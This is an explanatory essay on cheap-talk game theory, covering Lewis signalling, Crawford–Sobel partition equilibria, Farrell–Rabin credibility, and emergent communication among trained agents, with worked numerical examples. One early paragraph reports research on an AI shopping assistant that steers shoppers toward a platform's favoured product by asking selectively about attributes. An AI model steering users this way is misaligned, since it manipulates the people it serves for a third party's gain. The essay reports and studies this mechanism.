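# Cheap talk and positive signalling: when messages between separately optimised agents are honest or helpful

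## Speakers, listeners and messages that cost nothing

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Most everyday speech is cheap talk. The speaker knows something that the listener does not, and the listener has to act. The theory of cheap talk describes when words can carry information between them even though each pursues their own interests. Philosophers and economists worked out the basics from the late 1960s onwards, and researchers who train artificial agents to send each other messages have since adopted the theory's games and some of its vocabulary.

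Suppose a saver asks a bank adviser whether to buy a certain fund. The adviser has studied the fund and the saver has not. If the fund is good, both gain from a purchase. If it is bad, the saver loses money but the adviser still earns a commission. Saying "buy" is as easy as saying "don't buy", so the saver needs some reason to believe the advice. If the adviser would say "buy" in either case, the saver learns nothing about the fund from hearing it. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) describes how common lying makes listening pointless, and how there is no point in talking once nobody listens.

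Farrell and Rabin (1996) answer the puzzle in *Cheap Talk*, arguing against economists who dismiss costless messages altogether. Talk has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but people respond to it, and their responses affect payoffs. A misinformed listener makes mistakes. If the adviser's pay depends partly on how the client's savings do, those mistakes cost the adviser money too, so even a thoroughly selfish adviser has a reason to tell the truth. The strength of that reason depends on how far their interests overlap.

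Software now gives advice under the same kind of conflict. The platform behind an AI shopping assistant may earn more when the shopper picks a particular product, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how the platform could steer the choice without making a false statement. The assistant asks about an attribute on which the favoured product excels but not about one the shopper values more. Even if the shopper answers truthfully and the program that makes the final recommendation follows those answers faithfully, the shopper can end up with the worse product. The paper's test is synthetic, with no real customers, so it provides evidence about the mechanism but doesn't measure how much harm real shoppers suffer.

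### The basic game

The standard model has four steps. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets them out for graduate students roughly as follows.

1. Nature, which is game theory's word for chance, draws a state θ from probabilities that both players know.
2. The speaker sees θ and sends a message m.
3. The listener sees m but not θ, revises their beliefs about θ, and takes an action a.
4. The speaker receives a payoff u_S(a, θ) and the listener a payoff u_L(a, θ).

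Talk is called "cheap" here simply because the message m appears in neither payoff, so m can affect the players only by changing a.

In the third step the listener uses Bayes' rule, which weighs each state by how likely it was to begin with and by how often the speaker would send this message in it. Suppose that half of all funds are good, and the saver knows that the adviser says "buy" for every good fund and for half of the bad ones. Out of a hundred funds, the saver would hear "buy" for fifty good ones and twenty-five bad ones. Hearing "buy" therefore raises the probability that the fund is good from 1/2 to 50/75, or two thirds. If the adviser says "don't buy", the saver knows the fund is bad, since the adviser says this only about bad funds. If the adviser said "buy" for all hundred, the probability would stay at 1/2.

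To tell whether an adviser would really behave like that, we need a notion of strategies that fit together. The usual one for this game is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for the speaker, a strategy for the listener and a set of beliefs that meet three conditions. In every state, the speaker sends only messages that serve the speaker best, given how the listener will respond. After every message, the listener takes the best action given the listener's beliefs. After any message that the speaker sometimes sends, those beliefs follow from the speaker's strategy by Bayes' rule. For a message that the speaker never sends, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the definition leaves the belief open.

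The half-candid adviser fails the first condition if they care only about commission and the saver buys on hearing "buy". Such an adviser earns more by saying "buy" even when the fund is bad, and so would say it about every fund. Hearing "buy" then wouldn't change the saver's belief, and the saver would decide as if the adviser had said nothing.

That outcome is a babbling equilibrium: the speaker's choice of message does not depend on the state, and the listener takes the action that was best given the original probabilities. Every cheap-talk game has one, whatever the players' interests, because a speaker who will be ignored loses nothing by sending uninformative messages, and a listener who receives uninformative messages loses nothing by ignoring them. Farrell and Rabin reasonably think the equilibrium absurd when two people share a language and neither has any reason to lie. They add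 that "equilibrium" is a technical term here. A pair of strategies that meets the three conditions is consistent, but not necessarily a sensible forecast.

The term "cheap talk" refers to messages with three properties, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, lists as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". The paper studies firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm can announce "we are coming in" for free and still stay out, and its rivals cannot verify what it says. Costly signals lack the first property. They convey information because they are more costly for some speakers than for others. For example, completing a hard course of study can signal aptitude because it takes more effort for people who have little.

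In cheap talk, the adviser can say anything about any fund, and the saver can respond in any way. Wolitzky distinguishes this from three other kinds of model. In one, the speaker commits in advance to a disclosure policy. In another, the listener commits in advance to a way of responding. The third kind has hard information, meaning that the state limits what the speaker can say. Commitment by either player makes more outcomes possible.

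### Lewis's lanterns

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis studied a version of the game in which speaker and listener have exactly the same payoffs, so neither has a motive to mislead. The messages start with no meaning, so any meaning must come from how the two players use them. Lewis's own illustration, which *Communication and Representation* (2020) retells, is the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who signals to Paul Revere by hanging one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea.

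Let the two routes be equally likely, and let both men receive 1 if Revere prepares for the right route and 0 if he prepares for the wrong one. If the sexton hangs a different number of lanterns for each route, there are two ways to do it:

- S1: one lantern for land, two for sea.
- S2: two lanterns for land, one for sea.

Revere likewise has two ways of acting differently on the two messages:

- L1: prepare for land on seeing one lantern, for sea on seeing two.
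- L2: prepare for sea on seeing one lantern, for land on seeing two.

S1 with L1 and S2 with L2 are both perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. Either code earns 1 every time, and neither man could do better by changing his rule. The first was the one used historically, but swapping the lanterns in both rules at once leaves every payoff unchanged. Nothing in the game favours one code over the other, and in that sense the code is pure convention. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with an applicant who says "swordfish" to mean high ability and "sauerkraut" to mean low, which works perfectly well as long as the employer knows the code.

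Two people who want exactly the same thing can still be stuck in a babbling equilibrium, where the messages communicate nothing. In this example, the sexton hangs one lantern whatever happens, and Revere always prepares for land, which is right half the time. The sexton gains nothing by changing the signal while Revere ignores it, and Revere gains nothing by looking at a signal that never changes.

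Mutual information puts a number on the difference. For a state s and a message m it is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) · log₂ [ p(s, m) / ( p(s) · p(m) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and message. Each term compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit, the amount one learns from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

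Under S1 only two pairs occur, land with one lantern and sea with two, each with probability 1/2. If state and message were unrelated, each pair would have probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. Each pair is therefore twice as likely as it would be by chance, so each term is 1/2 · log₂ 2 = 1/2, and the two sum to 1 bit. S2 also gives 1 bit. Under babbling the pairs are land with one lantern and sea with one lantern. Each has probability 1/2, the same as if state and message were unrelated (1/2 · 1), so each term contains log₂ 1 = 0 and the total is 0 bits. The figure for the half-candid adviser is about 0.31 bits.

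The most information a message can carry about the state depends on how uncertain the receiver was beforehand. With three equally likely states, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give a maximum of 1.58 bits. If the army took the land route nine times in ten, even a perfect lantern code would carry only 0.47 bits, because Revere could usually have guessed the route without it.

However, a high figure does not guarantee success. The table also includes two cases that are not equilibria, because in each at least one player would gain by changing their rule.

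| Sexton and Revere | Average payoff | Information between state and message | Information between state and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with L1, or S2 with L2 (perfect codes) | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Babbling | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| S1 with L2, or S2 with L1 (crossed codes) | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| S1, while Revere ignores the lanterns | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With crossed codes, the lanterns fully reveal the route, but Revere prepares for the wrong one every time. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses this case to distinguish the amount of information in a signal from its successful transmission. When players have common interests, Skyrms counts transmission as perfect if the listener acts as they would have after seeing the state directly. By that test, crossed codes fail every time, which is worse than babbling.

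### Two ways to lose joint optimisation

Lewis assumed common interest, common knowledge and rational choice. Engineers who build communicating agents can get much the same result by training speaker and listener together to raise one shared reward (joint optimisation).

An influential example is *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on puzzles that no agent could solve from its own observations. In one of their two methods, the speaker's message during training is a real number that feeds straight into the listener's network. When the listener errs, the training procedure traces the error back through the message to calculate how each part of the speaker's network contributed, and adjusts that network accordingly, so the speaker does not have to learn by trial and error which messages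 work. After training, the agents exchange only discrete symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that a continuous channel like this in effect turns the two agents into a single large network.

In the other method, the agents still share a reward, but no error passes between them. In its simplest form, each agent trains its own network and treats the other as part of its environment. Coordination is fragile even with the shared reward. Foerster and colleagues point out that a useful message earns a reward only if the listener interprets it correctly and acts on it; otherwise training discourages the speaker from sending it again. Still, the two agents do all their learning together and toward the same goal.

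Joint optimisation can be absent because the goals differ, as they do for the saver and the adviser. The adviser may then lack a motive to inform the saver. They both speak English, so the saver understands what "buy" means and doubts only whether to believe it. Wolitzky notes that with identical interests an equilibrium exists in which the speaker reveals everything, while in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, no equilibrium gives either player more than babbling would. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between and finds that the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the state lies.

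A speaker and listener with the same goals may still lack a shared code if they learned apart. Suppose two sextons and two Reveres practise in separate pairs. One pair settles on S1 with L1, the other on S2 with L2, and both communicate perfectly. If they swap partners, each new pair has mismatched codes and scores 0, even though nobody is lying and everyone wants the others to succeed. If each pair is equally likely to settle on either code, a sexton and a Revere from different pairs will average 1/2, the same as they would with no lanterns. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) studies agents in this situation.

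A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Aligning the strangers' goals would not help because they already want the same thing, and a better dictionary would not make the adviser more honest.

To assess whether agents are communicating, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if changing the message it receives changes its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained agents that showed positive signalling while their partners did not show positive listening. They acknowledge that both definitions are very loose. Neither definition requires messages to be true or to serve anyone's interests. An adviser who reserved the word "buy" for bad funds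 would show positive signalling, and clients who bought those funds as a result would show positive listening.

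## How much information survives a conflict of interest

How much one player can tell another depends on how far apart their wishes are. The sexton can tell Revere everything because they want exactly the same thing, while an adviser who cares only about commission tells the saver nothing. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information gets through between these extremes, and the simplest version of their model gives exact figures.

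Suppose the saver now decides what share of their savings to put into the fund. The best share for the saver is θ. The adviser knows θ, while the saver considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the saver invests a share a, the saver loses (a − θ)² and the adviser loses (a − θ − b)², where b is a positive bias that both of them know. The adviser therefore wants the saver to invest θ + b. With b = 0.1, the adviser wants the saver to invest ten percentage points more than is best for the saver, but would also lose if the saver invested much more than that.

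With squared losses, the listener's best action after any message is the average of the states in which the speaker would have sent it.

### Why full revelation fails

Suppose the best share is 0.5 and b = 0.1. If the saver invests whatever share the adviser names, the adviser will say 0.6 and get the investment they want. A saver who expects this might subtract 0.1 from whatever the adviser says. Then "0.6" leads to an investment of 0.5, and the adviser does better by saying 0.7. If the saver subtracts 0.2, the adviser wants to add 0.3. However much the saver subtracts, the adviser wants to add 0.1 more, so no constant exaggeration is stable.

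Even a tiny bias b prevents full revelation, whether or not the messages are numbers. If the listener could work out the state from the message, a speaker in state θ could send the message for state θ + b and get their ideal action.

A speaker who always exaggerated by the same amount would gain nothing from it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses this game to test language models as speakers, notes that a listener who has learned the offset subtracts it. The listener then loses nothing and the speaker loses b², the same as if the speaker had told the truth.

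The argument needs states that lie close together. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a speaker in state 0 would rather claim the state is 1/4, because the resulting action is then 1/16 from the speaker's ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would overshoot the ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, and full revelation is an equilibrium. The speaker would still like to exaggerate slightly, but no state is close enough. If enough states are added in between, full revelation is no longer an equilibrium.

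### Why the speaker reports intervals

A speaker who cannot credibly give an exact number may still be able to give a range credibly. Suppose the adviser has two messages, "a little" and "a lot", which lead to investments of 0.15 and 0.65. If the client ought to invest 0.1, an adviser with b = 0.1 wants 0.2. "A little" falls short of that by 0.05 and "a lot" overshoots it by 0.45, so the adviser truthfully says "a little". With so few messages, the adviser can only lie by exaggerating a lot, which would move the investment further from the level the adviser wants.

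When the speaker can bring about either of two actions in equilibrium, a or a higher action a′, it prefers whichever is nearer to θ + b. It therefore switches from a to a′ at the state θ* where θ* + b is halfway between them. The listener takes action a only when the state is at most θ*. Because a is an average of such states, it is also at most θ*, and so at least b below the halfway point. Any two such actions must therefore be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. The states that lead to each action form an unbroken interval.

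Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium has this form, called a partition equilibrium, for a broad class of preferences in which both players want higher actions in higher states and the speaker always wants a higher action than the listener does.

With a uniform state and squared losses, we can also calculate the intervals. Let their lengths be ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_N, from the lowest interval to the highest. The listener responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary between interval j and interval j + 1 the speaker must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise speakers just to one side of it would want to send the other message. The lower midpoint lies ℓ_j/2 below the boundary and the upper one ℓ_{j+1}/2 above it, while the speaker's ideal action lies b above it. The ideal is equally far from both midpoints when

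ℓ_j/2 + b = ℓ_{j+1}/2 − b, which gives ℓ_{j+1} = ℓ_j + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The lengths must also add up to 1:

N·ℓ₁ + 4b·(0 + 1 + … + (N − 1)) = N·ℓ₁ + 2b·N(N − 1) = 1, which gives ℓ₁ = [1 − 2b·N(N − 1)] / N.

The lowest interval needs a positive length, so N(N − 1) must be smaller than 1/(2b). The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N_max = ⌈ −1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b) ⌉,

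where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Apart from changes in wording, there is one equilibrium for each number of intervals from 1, which is babbling, up to N_max. Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling is left. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist. They supplied a correct proof, and the theorem stands.

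### Two worked examples

With b = 0.1, the formula allows at most two intervals, because a third would require ℓ₁ to be negative. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the upper one 0.7, so the cut is at 0.3 and the saver invests 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, the adviser's ideal is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either investment.

The state falls in an interval of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and its mean squared distance from the interval's midpoint is then ℓ²/12. The listener's expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all intervals, here (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling there is one interval of length 1, and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A vague one-word message from a biased adviser thus removes more than 60% of the saver's expected loss. In the units of the lantern example, the message carries about 0.88 bits.

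The conflict makes the intervals uneven as well as reducing their number. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) gives the loss from two messages with a cut at t as [t³ + (1 − t)³]/12, which is lowest at t = 0.5. A cut there would reduce the saver's loss to 0.021, but the equilibrium cut is at 0.5 − 2b, which moves towards 0 as the bias b grows.

With b = 0.04 there are four intervals, of length 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The cuts are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the saver invests 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755. Advice is most precise when it runs against the adviser's bias, and the message that recommends the largest investment covers nearly half of all cases. The number of intervals can also overstate how much information gets through. For this bias, moving from the three-interval equilibrium to the four-interval one reduces the loss only from 0.0135 to 0.0132.

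Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The rows for biases of 0.1 and of 0.25 or more follow from the same formulas.

| Bias b | Intervals | Cuts | Listener's expected loss | Speaker's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 |
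| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0833 + b² |

### The speaker pays for the listener's distrust

In every row, the speaker's expected loss exceeds the listener's by exactly b². If e = a − θ is the listener's error, the speaker's loss is (e − b)² = e² − 2be + b². The listener always chooses the average state, so the error and the middle term both average zero, leaving the listener's expected loss plus b².

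The gap between the two players' expected losses is the same in every equilibrium, so before the state is known both prefer more informative equilibria. Both would do better still under full revelation, which with b = 0.1 would cut the adviser's expected loss from 0.041 to 0.01. An adviser who could commit in advance to telling the truth would therefore do so, but cheap talk does not allow that commitment.

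Once the adviser has seen θ, the adviser and the saver may no longer prefer the same equilibrium. If θ = 0.4, the adviser wants an investment of 0.5, which is what a saver who had heard nothing would choose. In the informative equilibrium, the saver invests 0.65. This adviser would therefore prefer babbling, even though it leaves advisers worse off on average. This comparison doesn't show which equilibrium real players would reach.

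### Comparisons across several dimensions

The results so far depend on the state having a single dimension, along which the speaker always exaggerates in the same direction. When the state has several dimensions, the speaker can compare them instead of exaggerating.

Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to choose one of them and does not care which. The buyer will take at most one. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller knows the values of the goods, and the buyer knows only the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the buyer expects 1/2 from either good and buys half the time. If the seller names the better good, the buyer expects 2/3 from it and buys two thirds of the time. The buyer would be just as likely to buy if the seller named the worse good instead,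 so the seller has nothing to gain by lying. Praising both goods would tell the buyer nothing, because the seller would do so whatever the goods were worth.

*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that a speaker whose preferences do not depend on the state can always make some credible comparison of this sort, even if they care more about one dimension than another. The proof is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with a listener whose best action is the average state. A straight line runs through a point in the middle of the possible states, and the speaker reports which side of it the state is on. The speaker may prefer the listener's response to "left" over the response to "right". If the line is rotated gradually through half a turn, it becomes the same line with its sides renamed, so the speaker now prefers the response to "right" by the same amount. At some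 angle in between, the speaker must be indifferent between the two responses and therefore willing to report truthfully. This argument does not work on a single scale, where there is no line to rotate.

The listener gains from any such comparison, but the speaker may not. Under babbling, where messages carry no information, the listener's action is the average of those the different messages would have led to. A speaker who prefers the more extreme actions to this average gains from talking, and one who prefers the average loses. Wolitzky doubts that the informative equilibrium is reasonable when the speaker loses, since the speaker would rather say nothing.

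### A speaker who wants the same thing in every state

Speakers who want the same outcome whatever the truth is can sometimes inform the listener, even without a second dimension. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the example of a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Whichever is good, the think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and 0 if neither passes. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 3/4 likely to be good, and at exactly 3/4 is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing.

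If the lawmaker followed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, and the recommendation would mean nothing. The think tank gets around this by making its favourite message less reliable:

1. If reform 2 is good, the think tank always recommends it.
2. If reform 1 is good, the think tank recommends reform 1 two thirds of the time and reform 2 one third of the time.
3. A lawmaker who hears "reform 1" knows that it is good and passes it, which gives the think tank 1.
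4. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" gives it a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4 and, being indifferent, passes it half the time. The think tank gets 2 · 1/2 = 1.

Both messages now earn the think tank 1, so it has no reason to deviate from the plan. Without talk it would get 0. Lipnowski and Ravid describe the mechanism as gaining credibility "by degrading self-serving information", and they prove a general version. If every message in a plan for informing the listener would earn the speaker more than silence, then some equilibrium earns the speaker at least as much as the plan's worst message. This holds even if the speaker wouldn't stick to the plan itself. In this example, telling the whole truth would earn the think tank 1 at worst, which is also the most it can get in any equilibrium.

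The added noise leaves the lawmaker worse off. In Wolitzky's version of the example, the lawmaker gets 1/3 for passing the good reform and −1 for passing the bad one. Full revelation would be worth 1/3 to the lawmaker, but the equilibrium is worth 1/9, all of which comes from the cases in which the think tank recommends reform 1.

A think tank that could commit to the same plan would do better. The lawmaker, still indifferent at 3/4, could then pass reform 2 every time, and the think tank would average (1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · 2 = 5/3. On a graph of the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief, a committed speaker can mix beliefs that yield different payoffs, while a speaker in cheap talk can mix only beliefs that yield the same payoff, because otherwise they would always send the more profitable message. *A belief-based approach to signaling* (Koessler, Laclau and Tomala, 2025) extends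 this geometric method to costly signals.

Lipnowski and Ravid also analyse a broker who earns a fee on every trade. In the equilibrium that is best for both the broker and the investor, the broker says only whether the investor's holdings should be above or below a certain level. That level does not depend on the fee, so an investor who pays a lower fee gets the same information.

In these equilibria, the speaker is indifferent between the messages but has to choose them with probabilities that depend on a state they do not care about. Wolitzky objects that if the speaker had even a slight private preference among the listener's actions, that preference, rather than the state, would determine the message. This seems to me a serious objection to using the model to predict behaviour, though it affects some equilibria more than others. No informative equilibrium survives all small changes in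 the speaker's preferences, but the one that is best for the speaker survives some of them.

### Longer conversations and useful noise

In the basic game, the speaker talks once. More rounds of talk can help, even though the listener has nothing to report, because the two players can use them to create a risk that makes the speaker more candid. Wolitzky works through an example by Krishna and Morgan (2004) with b = 0.1, where a single message can at best reveal whether the state is above or below 0.3.

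1. The adviser says whether θ is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the saver invests 0.1 and the conversation ends.
2. If it is above, the two hold a lottery that succeeds with probability 5/9.
3. If the lottery succeeds, the adviser says whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the saver invests 0.3 or 0.7. If it fails, the saver invests 0.6.

When θ is exactly 0.2, the adviser's ideal investment is 0.3. Saying "below" leads to an investment of 0.1 and a certain loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 and no loss if the lottery succeeds, or to 0.6 and a loss of 0.09 if it fails. The expected loss from saying "above" is therefore 4/9 · 0.09 = 0.04, so the adviser is indifferent between the two messages. At any lower θ, the adviser strictly prefers to say "below". Without the risk of failure, the adviser would say "above" at 0.2, and the first cut could not be sustained.

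The players can run the lottery themselves, without a trusted source of randomness. They each name a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They then divide the sum by 9, and the lottery succeeds if the remainder is 4 or less. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot influence the odds. The procedure lowers the saver's expected loss only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

A single message conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25, but a conversation still can. Krishna and Morgan, according to Wolitzky, found conversations that beat the best single message for biases up to 1/√8 (about 0.35), apart from the borderline case of 1/8. Aumann and Hart (2003) studied conversations of unlimited length in games with finitely many states and actions. They showed that the players need only alternate between messages from the speaker and joint lotteries. Their description of what such talk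 can achieve is very general but hard to apply outside simple examples.

Doubt about the speaker's knowledge can have a similar effect. Srivastava and colleagues add a chance that the speaker knows nothing and wants a low action. Such a speaker always sends the low message, and the listener, aware of this, responds to that message with a somewhat higher action. An informed speaker with an upward bias then loses less by sending the low message and sends it in more states. With b = 0.2 and a one-in-ten chance of an ignorant speaker, the cut between the two messages moves from 0.1 to about 0.23 under their formula. The listener's expected loss falls from 0.061 to 0.054, even after counting the cases in which the speaker knows nothing. If the ignorant speaker wants a high action instead, both the listener and the informed speaker are worse off.

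### Finding good equilibria, and how good they are

The interval formula makes the uniform case easy to solve, but a comparable shortcut is unlikely to exist for games with an arbitrary finite list of states and actions. Finding some equilibrium in these games is trivial, since babbling always is one. But *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the speaker's best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Even deciding whether any equilibrium gives the speaker more than babbling does is NP-complete, and so is the same question for the listener.

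The difficulty comes from grouping the states. In the games the proof constructs, the speaker earns a reward for grouping certain states under one message, but needs some of the same states to keep others from incurring a large penalty. Choosing the groups well amounts to solving a logical puzzle of a type known to be computationally hard. If the speaker could commit to a plan, a linear programme would find the best one efficiently.

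The result concerns the worst case, and the hard games have many states and many actions. It rules out only very close approximations. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof covers errors up to 1/113,792, a constant that Babichenko and colleagues did not try to improve. They give fast methods for games with a fixed number of states and for games with two actions. With two actions, either babbling is best for the speaker, or the speaker recommends their preferred action in each state and the listener obeys. The saver who must either buy a fund or leave it is in a two-action game.

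An equilibrium that is good for the speaker can still be inefficient. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, call an outcome efficient if no other way of assigning actions to states would make one player better off on average without hurting the other. An alternative counts even if the players would have no incentive to follow it. They find that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, a cheap-talk outcome can be efficient only if it involves no randomness. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the options, so unless the other player happens to be indifferent too, always choosing the option the other prefers would be an improvement.

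The result is harsher when the speaker wants the same thing in every state, because the outcome is then efficient only if the listener is certain to take the speaker's favourite action. This holds provided that each action is best for the listener under some belief and that the speaker is never indifferent between two actions. Any talk that changes what the listener does is therefore inefficient. In the think-tank example, when reform 2 is good, the lawmaker still rejects it half the time, although both players would prefer it to pass. But efficiency is a weak standard here, because always passing reform 2 would be efficient, and the lawmaker would lose 1/3 on average.

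An equilibrium without randomness can also be inefficient. The two-interval equilibrium for b = 0.1 uses no randomness, yet both players would do better on average under full revelation.

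## When a listener has reason to believe a message

Every game described so far with an informative equilibrium also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the message. The calculations therefore show how much a message could convey, but not that anyone will listen to it.

In games with costly signals, economists can often rule out implausible equilibria by considering how a listener should interpret a message that no speaker sends. If only able people could gain from taking an unusually hard course, an employer who unexpectedly meets someone who took it should conclude that this person is able. An equilibrium in which the employer concludes something else is implausible. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain why this method fails for cheap talk. Suppose that in equilibrium the adviser only ever says "buy". Because messages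 are costless, the adviser could instead choose at random among "buy", "don't buy" and every other phrase, in the same proportions for good and bad funds. The saver would still learn nothing and act as before, but no unused message would be left to interpret.

People who share a language start from a message's usual meaning, so Farrell and Rabin reject the argument that the lack of a built-in connection between sounds and facts makes babbling the natural outcome. Listeners then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the message, and the answer depends on the speaker's payoffs.

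### Sally and the two jobs

In Farrell and Rabin's main example, Sally applies for work at a company called Rayco. She knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job, which it wants to fill with someone able, and an undemanding one, which an able person would find boring and do badly. The table shows two versions of the game, with Sally's payoff first in each cell and Rayco's second.

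| Version | Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally wants the job that suits her | High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| | Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Sally always wants the demanding job | High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| | Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco learns nothing, it expects a payoff of 1/2 from giving Sally the demanding job and 3/2 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding one.

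In the first version, Sally can say how able she is. If her ability is high, she wants Rayco to know it, because she then gets 2 instead of 0. If it is low, she doesn't want Rayco to think it is high, because she would end up in a job she can't cope with. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. Both "my ability is high" and "my ability is low" meet this condition. Talking raises Sally's average payoff from 1/2 to 3/2 and Rayco's from 3/2 to 2.

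The second version changes only one payoff, giving a low-ability Sally 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work. She would now claim high ability too, so that claim is no longer self-signalling. The claim "my ability is low" isn't self-signalling either, because a low-ability Sally doesn't want Rayco to believe it. Rayco therefore gives Sally the undemanding job whatever she says. A high-ability Sally loses 2 as a result, because a low-ability Sally would say anything she could say to prove her ability.

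### Talking about plans

People also talk about what they intend to do. The speaker can still change their plans after sending the message, so the listener has more to consider.

Susan and Roberto are leaving work in separate cars and want to have dinner together. Their town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. Anyone who ends up alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe this only if it is true, so the message is self-signalling. If she thinks he believes her, she will want to go to Eatery 2 because she expects to find him there. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing, meaning that the speaker has an incentive to carry it out if the listener believes it.

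A message that passes both tests is about as credible as cheap talk can be. It can also lead to a better outcome than following a convention. If everyone in town knows that people who forget to name a place meet at the station, Susan and Roberto could rely on that and get 1 each, but with one sentence in the car park they get 3 each.

Credibility is harder to come by in two other games. Both are symmetric, so the table needs only the speaker's payoffs.

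| Game | Speaker's action | If the listener chooses high effort or stag | If the listener chooses low effort or rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | High effort | 7 | 5 |
| | Low effort | 8 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | 9 | 0 |
| | Rabbits | 8 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, low effort is better for each player whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both worked hard. Suppose Susan promises high effort. She wants Roberto to work hard whether or not she intends to keep her promise, so the promise is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing either, because she gains by breaking it even if he believes her. Roberto would still do better with low effort even if he believed her.

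The stag hunt is more contentious. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, do best if both hunt stag, but a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes this and joins in, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the announcement is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she prefers Calliope to hunt stag, which gets Artemis 8 instead of 7.

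The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such an announcement is worthless. Artemis would make it whatever she planned to do, so Calliope can infer from it only what Artemis wants her to do, which she already knew. Calliope's caution is reasonable given the payoffs. If Artemis hunts stag with probability p, Calliope gets 9p on average from hunting stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is at least 7/8.

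Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. A distinction Farrell drew in 1988 helps explain why. If Artemis chooses her prey before she speaks, Aumann's argument is compelling. If she first says she will hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, hunting stag becomes her best choice, and she has no reason to go back on what she said. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, considers both views internally consistent. Which one applies depends on what each hunter believes about the other.

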